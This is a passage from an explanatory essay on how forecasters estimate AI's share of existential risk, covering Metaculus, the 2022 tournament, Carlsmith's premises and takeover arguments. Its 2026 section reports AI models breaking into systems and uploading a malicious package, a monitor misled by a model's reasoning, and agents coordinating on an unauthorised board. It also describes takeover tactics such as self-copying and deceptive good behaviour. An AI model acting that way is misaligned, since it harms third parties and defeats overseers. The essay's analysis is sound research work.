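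The Metaculus share has fallen a lot. According to *Probability of AI-caused disaster*, it was 40% in early 2025, and the middle half of the answers ran from 15% to 75%. It was 30% when the question had 384 forecasters and 25% when it had 415. AI improved quickly over the same period, so the share should have risen if Metaculus users thought like the LEAP experts. Perhaps they came to think AI was easier to control than they had feared, or perhaps newcomers were more sceptical than the existing forecasters. The published totals don't show which.

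There are older reasons to be careful with the site's long-range forecasts. In the discussion under *Some global catastrophic risk estimates*, a summary of the series, one reader quotes a Metaculus user's half-joking advice to assign extinction the lowest possible probability, since nobody will collect points if it happens. Another reader replies that almost nobody forecasting for 2100 will be alive to collect points, so even a slight concern for accuracy should outweigh that incentive. Different people also answer different questions in the series, so the answers need not fit together. In September 2023 the forecasts for each cause added up to about 13%, while the forecast for the total later reached 35%.

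### The tournament of 2022

The most elaborate exercise of this kind was the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which the Forecasting Research Institute ran from June to October 2022. In it, 169 superforecasters and experts forecast dozens of dangers, argued in teams and revised their numbers. Because nobody can check a forecast for 2100 in time to pay the winner, the organisers rewarded people for predicting what the other participants would forecast, a method called reciprocal scoring.

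Hadshar, who wrote up the AI results with the Institute, lists the median superforecaster's probabilities for 2100:

| Cause | More than 10% of people die within five years | Fewer than 5,000 people left |
| --- | --- | --- |
| AI | 2.13% | 0.38% |
| Nuclear weapons | 4% | 0.074% |
| Engineered and natural pathogens | 1.8% | 0.012% |
| Other natural hazards | 0.05% | 0.0043% |
| Any cause, from a separate question | 9.05% | 1% |

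Dividing AI's figure by the total gives it 24% of the risk of catastrophe and 38% of the risk of extinction. But the named causes of extinction add up to only 0.47%, less than half of the 1% that superforecasters gave for extinction from any cause. If we divide by the sum of the named causes instead, AI's share of extinction risk is 81%. So the same forecasts can make AI a minority or a large majority of extinction risk, depending on how we interpret the part of the 1% that the named causes don't cover.

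Some of it may be unknown dangers, which belong in the total. Some may be an artefact of using medians. Suppose three forecasters put AI risk at 1%, 3% and 8%, and total risk at 2%, 20% and 10%. The median for AI is 3% and the median total is 10%, which makes AI's share 30%. But the forecasters' individual shares are 50%, 15% and 80%, with a median of 50%. The tournament figures in the table allow only the first calculation. LEAP's 67% comes from the second, which is the right way to find the typical forecaster's view.

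The tournament's AI experts were much more worried. Their median forecasts were 12% for an AI catastrophe by 2100 and 3% for extinction caused by AI by then. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* gives total risks of 20% and 6%, but these come from experts on all the dangers, including nuclear weapons and disease, while only about 30 AI experts supplied the 12% and 3%. Dividing one set by the other gives AI 60% of catastrophe risk and half of extinction risk, which probably overstates the AI experts' shares for AI. The Institute found that people who gave high figures for AI usually gave high figures for other risks too, so the AI experts' own totals were probably above 20% and 6%.

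### Why the share rises with the death toll

AI's share of the risk is larger for extinction than for catastrophe, both in the superforecasters' figures and on Metaculus. In the summary's tables, "near extinction" means at least 95% of people die within 25 years.

| Forecasters | What AI's figure is divided by | AI's share of catastrophe | AI's share of extinction or near extinction |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
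| Superforecasters, 2022 | Separate forecast of the total | 24% | 38% |
| Superforecasters, 2022 | Sum of named causes | 27% | 81% |
| Metaculus, June 2022 | Sum of named causes | 32% | 83% |
| Metaculus, September 2023 | Sum of named causes | 49% | 93% |

The superforecasters thought nuclear weapons were nearly twice as likely as AI to kill a tenth of humanity, but that AI was five times as likely as nuclear weapons to kill everyone. A nuclear war ends when the missiles run out, and a virus eventually runs short of new hosts. Some participants feared that an AI system would keep killing people to prevent them from switching it off, or because it needed the resources they live on. Others replied that millions of people live in remote places, and that an AI would have little reason to make the great effort of hunting them down.

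Metaculus users have forecast how likely different catastrophes are to kill at least 95% of people if they occur. The forecast for an AI catastrophe is 30% on one recent page. In autumn 2024, the forecasts were 5% for a nuclear catastrophe and 8% for a biological one. If AI causes 25% of catastrophes and the rest are about as likely to kill that many people as nuclear and biological ones, AI accounts for 56% to 67% of the risk of near extinction. So a forecaster can consistently think that AI is a minority cause of catastrophe and the main cause of extinction.

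That 30% isn't stable either. It was 65% in September 2024, about 50% in early 2025 and 22% in August 2025. At 22%, AI's share of near extinction would be between 48% and 59%.

The share also rises with the length of the forecast. Superforecasters in the tournament gave AI about 1% of catastrophe risk up to 2030, 19% up to 2050 and 24% up to 2100. They saw AI as a future danger, whereas nuclear weapons could already be used. The formula for misalignment's share includes this effect through the chance that advanced AI is built, which is higher over a longer period.

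The tournament's evidence on faster progress is weaker than it looks. In a survey afterwards, the organisers asked participants to suppose that artificial general intelligence arrived by 2070. Among the superforecasters who answered, the median for extinction by 2100 was then 1%, compared with 0.225% for AI-caused extinction in the tournament itself. Hadshar describes this as a more than fourfold increase. But the later question asked about human extinction without saying that AI had to cause it. Superforecasters had already put extinction from any cause at 1%, so some of the increase may come from including other dangers. LEAP's comparison is better because it uses the same questions for both scenarios.

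### The optimizer's curse

A forecaster who ranks many dangers will tend to overestimate whichever comes top. This is a form of the optimizer's curse, which also explains why auction winners often pay too much, since the highest bid usually comes from somebody who overestimated the prize. The blogger titotal applied the optimizer's curse to existential risk in 2026, in *Are top existential risk estimates 50,000 times too high*.

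One of titotal's examples has two threats. Threat A has a 0.25% chance of causing extinction, but the forecaster overestimates it eightfold, at 2%. Threat B has a 1% chance, and the forecaster gets it nearly right, at 1.1%. A then looks like the bigger danger, with 65% of the risk instead of its true 20%. Multiplying both estimates by eight would not have changed the shares, but the curse does change them because it inflates the highest estimates most.

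titotal then built a simulation to see how large the effect might be. It has four steps:

1. Draw 100 threats with true probabilities from a power law, in which threats ten times as dangerous are ten times as rare. No threat is below 1 in 10 million.
2. Multiply each true probability by a random error. About two-thirds of the time the estimate is within a factor of 100 of the truth, in either direction, and otherwise it is further off. Any estimate above 100% becomes 100%.
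3. Rank the estimates, pick the highest, and compare it with that threat's true probability.
4. Repeat several thousand times.

In the median run, the forecaster overestimated the top threat 60,000 times over. In one run, a threat that appeared to have a 6.64% chance of destroying humanity really had a 0.00002% chance. The result changes a great deal with the inputs:

| Inputs | Median overestimate of the top threat |
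| --- | --- |
| As described above | 60,000 times |
| 10 threats instead of 100 | About 1,000 times |
| 1,000 threats instead of 100 | About a million times |
| True risks more spread out, and errors smaller | Over 100 times |
| 1,000 threats, true risks closer together, and errors larger | About a trillion times |

titotal also tried a version in which half the threats were "grounded", with typical errors of a factor of 10, and half were "speculative", with typical errors of a factor of 100. The worst-looking speculative threat appeared 175 times as dangerous as the worst-looking grounded one, but the grounded one was really four times as dangerous. Ord's figure for AI is 100 times his figure for nuclear war. titotal points out that if Ord is much less sure about AI, he could correct for the curse and reasonably conclude that nuclear war is the bigger threat.

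The idea is correct, and people who estimate existential risk should take it seriously. But the factor of 60,000 deserves less weight, because it follows almost entirely from the first two steps. Under titotal's power law, a given threat has a 1% chance of having a probability above 1 in 100,000, so the worst of 100 threats is typically around that level. The chance that any of the 100 has a true probability of 10% or more is about 1 in 10,000. Anyone who accepts these inputs has therefore practically ruled out a 10% risk from AI before considering any arguments about it. Someone who replied to titotal raised this objection and added that the simulated forecaster never updates on evidence.

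Another reader complained that the true risks vary too little and the errors too much. The true risks have a standard deviation of about 0.43 powers of ten, compared with 2 for the errors. Real differences between threats therefore produce less than 5% of the variance in the estimates (measured in powers of ten), and the rest is noise. titotal responded by reducing the standard deviation of the errors to 1.5 powers of ten and spreading the true risks further apart, which raises the share from real differences to about a quarter. The table's "over 100 times" comes from this revised version. In defence of large errors, titotal notes that the highest and lowest answers to some survey questions differ by 11 powers of ten.

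But the spread between individual forecasts doesn't measure the error in the group's median. If people's mistakes are independent, they largely cancel, and the median of a hundred forecasts is much more accurate than a typical one. If everybody makes the same mistake, it doesn't cancel, and titotal suspects that early writers in a small community overrated AI and that their students, readers and colleagues inherited the error. One reply is that people identified the danger from AI long before anybody ranked it against other threats, and that AI researchers with quite different backgrounds, such as Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, later reached similar conclusions. It is hard to tell from the forecasts alone whether people agree because they each examined the evidence or because they adopted the view from one another.

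We don't need to settle this to assess misalignment's share. AI would lose its majority in Ord's table if his AI entry were only about 10% too high, and nobody could claim that much precision. A careful reader should lower the top entry somewhat and the well-understood ones by less. How much to lower them depends on how much of the estimate the reader thinks is noise, which the simulation takes as an input.

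Even a forecaster who accepts the simulation can have good reason to work on the top threat. Some of titotal's readers observed that when all the estimates are equally noisy, the threat with the highest estimate is still the best one to work on, although that estimate is almost certainly too high. If some estimates are noisier than others, the top grounded threat may be a better choice than a speculative one that has a higher estimate. Other readers argued for spreading money between causes, which makes sense if each extra dollar on a cause achieves less than the one before.

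### Whether such probabilities mean anything

Narayanan and Kapoor (2024), in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, go further than titotal. They think there is no good way to estimate the probability of extinction from AI, and that governments should ignore such estimates.

Narayanan and Kapoor consider three ways to justify a probability: similar past cases, a theory, and the forecaster's own judgement. An insurer can count the accidents of similar drivers, but nothing is similar enough to human extinction by AI. Forecasters have tried animal extinctions and the industrial revolution, and neither is much evidence of whether people would lose control of a superintelligent machine. Astronomers can estimate the risk from asteroids without past extinctions because they have a theory. They know how often small asteroids hit the Earth, can extrapolate to large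 ones, and can calculate how much dust an impact would throw up. Narayanan and Kapoor call forecasts of extinction by AI "feelings dressed up as numbers" because, with no such theory for AI, forecasters have only their own judgement to rely on.

In the tournament, a quarter of the AI experts put the probability of extinction from AI by 2100 at 12% or more, while a quarter of the superforecasters gave a probability indistinguishable from zero on the published graph. Participants had spent months reading each other's arguments, with prizes for being persuasive, but few changed their minds. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* describes a second exchange of arguments, among 22 people chosen because they disagreed. The worried group gave a 20% chance of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100, and the sceptics gave 0.12%. If both groups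 thought other causes added two percentage points, AI's share of the total risk would be 91% for the worried group and 6% for the sceptics.

Narayanan and Kapoor use a thought experiment to argue that a good track record can't show which group to believe. One forecaster knows the true probability of every event and reports it. Another also knows it but never gives a figure below 1%, and so overstates a one-in-a-million risk by a factor of 10,000. But if probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 100%, the two differ on only one event in a hundred, and their scores differ only slightly on that one. The average difference in their scores is about 1 in 10,000 per forecast, which is easily hidden by chance. Showing that the first forecaster is better would take roughly a hundred million forecasts under the usual logarithmic scoring rule, and about a trillion under the other common rule, the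 Brier score.

They also list reasons to expect estimates of AI risk to be too high. People who become AI researchers tend to believe that AI will change the world. Many forecasters belong to communities that worry about existential risk. In the tournament, 42% of experts had attended an effective altruism meetup, compared with 9% of superforecasters. The scoring rule also encourages high estimates, because the penalty is infinite for giving zero probability to something that happens, but very small for overstating the probability of something that doesn't.

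Some of these biases can lower AI's *share*, though. Forecasters who never go below some minimum inflate the smallest risks most. If the superforecasters had refused to give any cause of extinction less than 0.1%, their AI figure would still have been 0.38%, but nuclear weapons, pathogens and other natural hazards would all have risen to 0.1%. AI's share of the sum would have fallen from 81% to 56%. If the superforecasters did inflate small risks like this, correcting for it would raise AI's share. Correcting for the selection of people who worry about AI in particular would lower it.

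Some framing effects may cancel out too. A reader of the Institute's tournament announcement noticed that members of the public gave estimates of extinction about a million times lower when they answered in odds, such as 1 in 1,000, than when they answered in percentages. An effect that large makes their answers a very poor guide to the absolute risk. An Institute employee expected a smaller effect on experts, who had mostly thought about the subject before, and on superforecasters, who are used to probabilities. If the format moves every estimate by the same factor, AI's share of the risk doesn't change. But it may not, because people with strong views about nuclear war and only vague ones about AI might shift one estimate much more than the other.

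Narayanan and Kapoor argue that a government shouldn't restrict people's freedom on the basis of numbers it can't justify to them, so those who want restrictions have to make their case without relying on these probabilities. One reader replied that if nobody can estimate the risk, nobody can be confident in Narayanan and Kapoor's own view that restricting AI would be unnecessary or would increase the risk. The reply is right, and it applies to AI's share of the risk as well. If we can't trust a forecast that AI makes up 67% of the risk, we have no better grounds for saying it makes up 10%. A funder with money to give away this year still has to decide how to divide it, and can't work that out from the fact that the numbers are unreliable.

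### Forecasters' record on AI progress

Forecasters have mostly underestimated AI progress, which can be scored, unlike their views on extinction. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* (2025) scores 38 of the tournament's 172 questions. On four measures of AI progress, superforecasters had given the actual outcomes an average probability of 9.7%, and experts 24.6%. The biggest surprise was an AI system performing at gold-medal level in the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025. Superforecasters had given that a 2.3% chance, and experts 8.6%.

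The same people were too optimistic about green hydrogen and machines that capture carbon dioxide from the air, so they weren't pessimistic about technology in general. Across all 38 questions, superforecasters and experts were about equally accurate, and individuals in both groups did no better than simply assuming that nothing would change. The more accurate forecasters didn't give systematically higher or lower estimates of existential risk. The superforecasters' general reputation is therefore a weak reason to prefer their 0.38% to the AI experts' 3%, and their record on AI is worse.

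Todd (2026), in *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, found the same pattern after scoring forecasts against 18 months of AI progress. Superforecasters and the public had underestimated progress most, AI experts had underestimated it less, and the heads of AI companies had been slightly too optimistic. In a March 2025 article, Todd had argued that there was a significant chance of artificial general intelligence by 2030. Many people dismissed the article as hype, but its figures for AI's capabilities at the end of 2026 also turned out too low.

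However, there is some evidence that forecasts one year ahead can be quite good. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* compared the median answers in a survey with the results at the end of that year. On FrontierMath, a benchmark of extremely hard mathematics problems, the median forecast was 40% and the best result was 40.7%. The large misses were again too low, by 20 percentage points on Cybench, a test of hacking skill, and by about 13 points on OSWorld, a test of simple computer use.

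How much this should raise AI's share depends on why a person's estimate was low. A forecaster who gave AI a small share because advanced AI seemed a century away should raise it a lot, but a mathematics competition gives little reason to raise it if the forecaster expected people to keep control of advanced AI. In the tournament's follow-up survey, the experts' unconditional estimate of the chance of extinction from AI was nine times the superforecasters'. When both groups were told to assume that artificial general intelligence would arrive by 2070, the experts' estimate for extinction was still six times as high. The two questions were worded differently, but most of the disagreement seems to have been about what advanced AI would do rather than when it would arrive.

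The LEAP experts' figures put total risk this century at about 7% in the Institute's slow-progress scenario, with AI contributing 2 percentage points, and about 15% in its rapid-progress scenario, with AI contributing 10. If these are the only two possibilities, AI makes up half of the overall risk when the rapid scenario has about a 35% chance.

The closest thing to a published probability is lower. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Introducing LEAP* reports that the average expert expected 23% of the panel to say, in 2030, that the state of AI most closely matched the rapid scenario. Using 23% as the chance of the rapid world puts AI's share at about 45%. But 23% isn't really a probability of the rapid world, as titotal pointed out and the Institute accepted by changing its wording. An expert could give that forecast while being certain that most of the panel wouldn't choose "rapid".

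Since then the panel has come to expect faster progress. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, both groups expected AI to have a larger effect on society by 2040 than they had nine months earlier, and superforecasters' forecasts had shifted about twice as much as experts'. In April and May 2026, the median expert predicted that by the end of the year AI could complete software tasks that take a person 3.4 hours, with 80% reliability. On May 8, while the survey was still open, the evaluation organisation METR published a result of 3.1 hours for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model. Even so, the median expert didn't expect artificial general intelligence, under the Institute's demanding definition, until 2050.

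If the rapid world were certain, AI's share for the median expert would be 67%. Misalignment would then have to cause three-quarters of the AI catastrophes to account for half of the total.

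## How likely misaligned AI is to cause a permanent catastrophe

Most group forecasts combine misalignment with every other harm from AI, so we have to look at the arguments about misalignment itself to estimate *m*, the chance that misaligned AI causes an existential catastrophe if people build advanced AI. AI researchers often put the chance of an AI catastrophe at 10% or 20%, and sometimes far higher, according to Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026). But two people who both answer 10% may disagree about nearly every step in reaching that number.

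Carlsmith (2021), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, separates the steps and gives each a probability. He wrote the report at Open Philanthropy, the funder now called Coefficient Giving. It concerns AI systems that beat the best humans at some tasks that bring real power, such as scientific research, military strategy or persuasion. The systems also make and carry out plans, and they understand the world well enough to see what more power would do for them. The argument has six premises, each of which assumes that the earlier ones are true:

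1. By 2070, people will be able to build such systems at an affordable cost (65%).
2. There will be strong incentives to build them (80%). The main doubt is that collections of narrower tools might do the same work.
3. It will be much harder to build systems that don't seek power in unintended ways than to build ones that do but still look attractive to use (40%).
4. Some of the systems that people deploy will seek power in ways that together cause over $1 trillion of damage, or about six times the cost of Hurricane Katrina (65%).
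5. This power-seeking will grow until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power (40%).
6. That loss will be an existential catastrophe (95%).

Multiplying these probabilities gives 5.1%. Carlsmith would add a percentage point or two for catastrophes that don't fit every premise. When he tried the lowest and highest values he found plausible for each premise, the result ranged from about 1% to 40%. In May 2022 he raised his overall estimate to above 10%.

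Premise 1 roughly corresponds to *b*, the chance that people build advanced AI. Dividing the 5.1% by premise 1's 65% gives an *m* of about 8%. The later estimate implies an *m* above 10% whatever the value of *b*, and above 15% if *b* is still 65%.

### Does multiplying six numbers bias the answer?

Carlsmith acknowledges that his method may make his estimate too low. Premise 5 assumes that misaligned systems have already done a trillion dollars of damage, and a forecaster who hasn't fully imagined how badly things must have gone by then will give too low a probability. People also avoid very high probabilities. Someone who never gives a premise more than 90% can't get past 53% after multiplying six of them, however likely they think the conclusion is. The conclusion can also come true when a premise is false, for example if nobody wants to deploy a dangerous system but a laboratory releases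 one by accident.

Nate Soares, a researcher who reviewed the report, used three steps instead of six and gave them probabilities of 85%, 95% and 95%, which multiply to 77%. But the number of steps explains little of the gap between 77% and 5%. Carlsmith also tried three steps, with probabilities of 65%, 35% and 20%, and still got about 5%. He didn't think this proved much, since by then he was used to thinking in six steps.

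Carlsmith's *Superforecasting the premises in “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”* (2023) provides a better test. The forecasting company Good Judgment had superforecasters review the report, estimate the probability of each premise, and then estimate the overall probability of catastrophe directly. Ben Garfinkel, an AI governance researcher and one of the field's better-known sceptics of this argument, also reviewed the report.

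| Premise | Carlsmith | Superforecasters | Garfinkel |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1. Possible and affordable by 2070 | 65% | 80% | 30% |
| 2. Strong incentives | 80% | 90% | 80% |
| 3. Alignment much harder | 40% | 58% | 15% |
| 4. Over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 25% | 50% |
| 5. Humanity permanently loses power | 40% | 5% | 30% |
| 6. This is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 40% | 75% |
| Product of the six | 5.1% | 0.2% | 0.4% |
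| Overall estimate | 5% | 1% | 0.4% |

The superforecasters' direct estimate was five times the product of the probabilities they gave each premise. Some of that gap may arise because the product of medians needn't equal the median of the products. But the gap also fits the worry that many-step arguments produce probabilities that the people making them find too low.

The superforecasters thought alignment would be harder than Carlsmith did. Their overall estimate was so low because they were confident that people would contain the damage, and they doubted whether a permanent loss of power would count as an existential catastrophe. Carlsmith considers the second issue mostly ethical, and he sees less reason to defer to forecasters on ethics. Their written arguments hardly changed his mind, but their low numbers made him somewhat more sceptical of his own view.

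Garfinkel, by contrast, doubts the early premises. His numbers give an *m* of about 1.4%. He has also put the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI in the next century at 0.1% to 1%, which he called low, but not uniquely low, among people who work on the subject. That range includes AI risks other than misalignment.

### Why a takeover could be permanent

Contamination from a nuclear meltdown is hard to clean up, but as Carlsmith notes, it isn't trying to spread. A misaligned AI system with a goal that people oppose would have a reason to resist attempts to stop it. It could copy itself onto computers around the world, so that its operators could never be sure they had deleted every copy. If people built a defence, the system could study it and look for ways around it. It could also behave well for years after deployment and act against people only once resistance was hopeless.

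Some things that restrain human aggressors wouldn't restrain a misaligned AI. Nuclear deterrence depends on having a target to retaliate against, and an AI spread across many countries may not offer one. It could also release a biological virus without risking infection.

Recovering from an AI takeover would also be harder than recovering from a war or a pandemic, where survivors can start to rebuild as soon as the deaths stop. Survivors of a takeover would have to rebuild against an opponent that is still there, is more capable than they are, and would lose something if they succeeded. This is a good reason to think that a completed takeover would probably last, but not that one will happen.

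### Reasons for a low figure

Developers control how they train AI, so they may be able to give it goals that generalise well, meaning that a system that behaves well in training also behaves well in new situations. Carlsmith thinks that training hard against all observable power-seeking might help a lot. Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne point out in *AI Survival Stories* that humanity would also survive if AI systems were merely indifferent to it, for example because they only cared about obscure mathematics.

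Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, challenges the instrumental convergence thesis, the standard reasoning that power helps with almost any goal. Some version of the thesis is hard to deny. A system that runs a warehouse could probably do its job better with more robots, but it doesn't follow that the system would try to overthrow the government to get them. Thorstad argues that the case for catastrophe needs a strong version of the thesis, and that none of its leading defenders has established one. When he reviewed the six premises, he put their combined probability at 0.00002%, or one in five million.

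Thorstad may well be right that nobody has proved the strong version. But a gap in an argument for catastrophe is not evidence that AI will be safe, and a probability as low as one in five million requires a lot of such evidence. There are also specific reasons to doubt that it will be easy to give AI good goals. If developers penalise a system whenever they catch it lying, it may learn to tell only the lies they won't catch. Cappelen and colleagues add that indifferent systems wouldn't meet commercial demand. If one flew off into space to do mathematics, its makers would build another that was more useful to them. Companies want AI workers that pursue long-term goals on their behalf, often at the expense of other people.

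Failures may appear early, while they are still easy to correct, because weak systems are worse at hiding what they do and easier to switch off. Carlsmith expects many such warnings, which is one reason he puts premise 4 no higher than 65%. People have also backed away from dangerous technologies before. After several nuclear accidents, countries such as the United States built far fewer reactors than they might have.

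But warnings may also become rarer because a more capable system is better at predicting which attempts people would notice. It may stop making those attempts while its goals stay the same, which would look like progress from the outside. Even a clear warning may not be enough. Scientists first calculated the greenhouse effect in 1896, and greenhouse gas emissions are still a problem. Cappelen and colleagues argue that small accidents are likely but rarely lead to bans, while an accident large enough to cause a ban is unlikely to come in time. Governments haven't banned the machines that cause air pollution, even though it kills about seven million people a year.

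These points make the superforecasters' 5% for premise 5 look overconfident, though they don't show that failure to correct AI is the normal case. That estimate is conditional on misaligned systems having already done a trillion dollars of damage, so early corrections must have failed.

A misaligned system would also have to contend with other AI. By the time anyone can build such systems, people will have much better tools for detecting and stopping them, many of which will themselves use AI. Misaligned systems with different goals might also get in each other's way. This is a strong objection to scenarios in which a single machine outwits a world like today's. The objection is weaker if most of the leading systems are misaligned, because they could compete with each other and still leave people with no power. Carlsmith observes that chimpanzees are no better off because no single human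 rules the world. The objection is also weaker if safe AI costs more or works less well than unsafe AI, because people defending themselves with safe systems will then be at a disadvantage.

A takeover would also be hard logistically. A system would need computing power, money, factories and laboratories, and would have to get them without people noticing. A new semiconductor plant costs billions of dollars. A system that outperforms the best individual human might still not outperform large organisations that have good technology of their own. Killing everyone, including people in remote places, would be harder still.

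These difficulties are a better argument against extinction than against existential catastrophe. A system could gain a lot of power by selling people things they want. It wouldn't have to capture factories and weapons if companies and armies handed them over because it ran them better. People might then permanently lose control of the future while most of them were still alive.

### Four ways to survive

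Cappelen and colleagues turn the question around. Instead of asking how AI might destroy humanity, they ask how humanity might survive, and find four main ways:

- **Technical plateau:** scientific barriers stop AI from ever becoming powerful enough.
- **Cultural plateau:** humanity bans the research.
- **Alignment:** AI becomes extremely powerful, but its goals give it no reason to destroy us.
- **Oversight:** some powerful systems do have such goals, but people reliably detect and disable them.

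Humanity is destroyed only if all four fail. By "destroyed" they mean extinction, a drastic fall in population lasting thousands of years, or a loss of people's ability to make meaningful choices. They work through several outlooks, giving each layer a chance of success on the assumption that the earlier ones have failed. The first two layers determine whether extremely powerful AI exists, and the last two determine what happens if it does, so we can calculate something close to *b* and *m* from their numbers:

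| Outlook | Chance that each layer works, in the order above | Extremely powerful AI (*b*) | Destruction if it exists (*m*) | Overall chance of destruction |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Strong optimist | 90%, 90%, 90%, 90% | 1% | 1% | 0.01% |
| Moderate optimist | 50%, 50%, 50%, 50% | 25% | 25% | 6% |
| Alignment fan | 10%, 20%, 50%, 40% | 72% | 30% | 22% |
| Cultural plateau fan | 5%, 30%, 20%, 10% | 67% | 72% | 48% |
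| Pessimist | 10%, 10%, 10%, 10% | 81% | 81% | 66% |

The moderate optimist's 6% is close to Carlsmith's original 5%, but the moderate optimist's *m* is much higher, at 25% rather than 8%. The 6% is low mostly because the moderate optimist thinks AI will probably never become powerful enough to be dangerous. If AI were certain to become that powerful, the chance of destruction would rise from 6% to 25%, even if the outlook for alignment were no worse.

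Cappelen and colleagues offer the probabilities as illustrations, not measurements. They conclude that the risk is significant, "say at least 5%". They argue that even somebody who gives the two plateaus an 80% chance must give alignment and oversight together at least a 75% chance to get the total risk below 5%. That is correct, but a sceptic could accept that alignment and oversight have that high a chance. Garfinkel's *m* of 1.4% implies a nearly 99% chance that powerful AI leads to no such catastrophe.

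The numbers are also higher than they would be for this century because Cappelen and colleagues consider the next few thousand years. Much of their case against oversight depends on this longer time frame. Every safety measure has some fallible part, such as a tired human supervisor or a faulty off switch, and small risks accumulate. A risk of 0.1% a year comes to about 10% over a century and 86% over two thousand years. They argue that even if AI also improves safety, the danger will sometimes outpace those improvements for a while, and one such period could be enough to cause a catastrophe.

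But risks accumulate like this only if they stay roughly constant. If the yearly risk started at 0.1% and halved every decade, the total risk over all future time would be only about 2%. So the argument against oversight depends on whether each new generation of AI brings new danger, and whether people ever stop building new ones.

### What the evidence of 2026 shows

When Carlsmith wrote his report, most of the evidence about misaligned agents was theoretical, but there are now real failures to examine. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) covers four cases in which the company's Claude models broke into other organisations' computer systems during security tests. The models were told they had no internet access, but a set-up mistake had left them connected. Anthropic found that the models explained away evidence that their targets were real, and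 that they recklessly pursued the task even when this could do harm. In the worst case, Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to a public software library, and 15 systems installed it. When researchers replayed the episode with clearer signs that the internet was real, the model stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous.

Some details give reason to doubt that misalignment will be corrected early. Anthropic's tests before release hadn't revealed misalignment this serious. One of the break-ins happened in January, and the company didn't find it until August. An AI monitor designed to catch sabotage would have missed the Mythos 5 case, because the model's stated reasoning led the monitor to conclude that everything was simulated. That failure is also evidence against the hope that AI systems will keep each other in check.

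Other details are reassuring. The models pursued only the tasks they had been given, and Anthropic found no sign that they hid their actions or worked together. In a simulated version of the test, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, compared with about 30% for two newer models. But the newer models did so only after concluding that they were in a simulation. They were right, so nobody knows how they would behave outside one. AI agents have also acted together in another case. METR, an evaluation organisation, investigated an attack by OpenAI agents on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. It reported in August 2026 that about 700 agents had taken part, and that agents had communicated on an unauthorised message board.

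Developers sometimes act on the results of alignment tests. Reuters reported in September 2026 that OpenAI had shelved a model it planned to release the next month, because the model fell short of the company's standards in alignment tests. OpenAI's safety overview of GPT-6 Astra, an earlier model, describes alignment tests that can block a model even from use inside the company. Optimists predicted this kind of correction, but it works only for failures that the tests detect, and only at companies willing to give up a release.

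Research on fixing failures is also going well. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) had AI agents invent training methods to reduce ten known problems, including deception and sycophancy. The best methods worked on a test that the agents hadn't optimised for, and on models up to 4.7 times larger than the original. Giving the agents human researchers' ideas to start from didn't improve the results. If AI can do alignment research this well, safety is more likely to keep pace with ability. But people already know how to measure these problems, and the failure that matters most for *m* is one where a system scores well on every measurement because it recognises what the measurements are for.

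How much these failures should change an estimate of *m* depends on how much more likely they are in a world heading for catastrophe than in one that isn't. Someone who starts at 10% and thinks they are twice as likely should move to about 18%. But a safe world might produce just as many failures, because weak systems misbehave and people learn from it, and someone who believes that should stay at 10%. Carlsmith expected warnings in both kinds of world, so the failures alone don't distinguish them very well.

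The evidence bears mainly on his third and fourth premises. It shows that companies can train useful systems that do serious unintended harm, and that their tests can miss this. The harm was tiny compared with a trillion dollars, and the evidence is almost no help in judging premise 5, whether a much more capable system could take power from everybody and keep it. A run of successful fixes couldn't rule that out either, since today's systems may be too weak to show the behaviour in question. Fixes that hold up in systems that can reliably tell a test from the real world would be more useful evidence.

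### From takeover to extinction

Some people who study these failures closely think the danger is large and near. Buck Shlegeris, who runs the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, in 2026 put the chance of an AI takeover within ten years at about 35%. He mostly agrees with his colleague Ryan Greenblatt about what would follow. In *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover*, Greenblatt estimates that a takeover by misaligned AI has about a 25% chance of causing human extinction within 300 years, and that on average about half the people alive would die.

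Greenblatt's 25% combines three ways in which people might die out:

- **Industrial expansion, about 15%.** AI systems that didn't care about people at all would probably kill them as a side effect of building on a huge scale, for example by boiling the oceans. But sparing people would probably delay the expansion by less than a month and cost less than a billionth of the resources the systems could eventually reach. Greenblatt thinks there is an 85% chance that they would care at least a little, or have some outside reason to keep people alive, and that this would usually be enough.
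- **A wish to harm people, about 4%.** Training might leave a system with strange preferences about humans in particular.
- **The takeover itself, about 5%.** Killing people might make it easier to seize power or hold on to it, especially for a system that wasn't overwhelmingly strong.

The 85% is the weakest number here. One reader who accepted the structure of the argument put the chance that AI would care even a little at no more than 10% to 15%, which would make extinction far more likely than not. The reader thought that alignment good enough to make AI care about people would probably have prevented a takeover. John Clark Levin expects either relatively few deaths or extinction. He argues that people would fight back rather than let factories gradually kill them.

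Multiplying Shlegeris's 35% by Greenblatt's 25% gives about a 9% chance of extinction from a takeover that starts within ten years. The chance of an existential catastrophe could be much higher, because anyone who survived a takeover would still have lost control of their future. If 95% of takeovers are existential catastrophes, as in Carlsmith's sixth premise, the chance is 33%. With the superforecasters' 40% for the same premise, it is 14%. So people who agree on how likely a takeover is and how many people would die in it can still differ by more than a factor of two in their estimates of existential risk.

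Misalignment's share of existential risk depends heavily on which of these estimates is used. If advanced AI is certain to arrive, an *m* of 33% makes misalignment the majority of existential risk unless the residual risk is above about 50%. That threshold falls to about 9% with Carlsmith's original 8%, and to 1.4% with Garfinkel's premises.

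## How likely nuclear war, pandemics and other dangers are to be permanent

Other dangers could outweigh misaligned AI only if their damage were permanent as well as deadly, and forecasters mostly doubt that it would be permanent. The median superforecaster's figures in the 2022 tournament imply that about one in 54 nuclear catastrophes, one in 150 pathogen catastrophes and one in six AI catastrophes would practically wipe out humanity.

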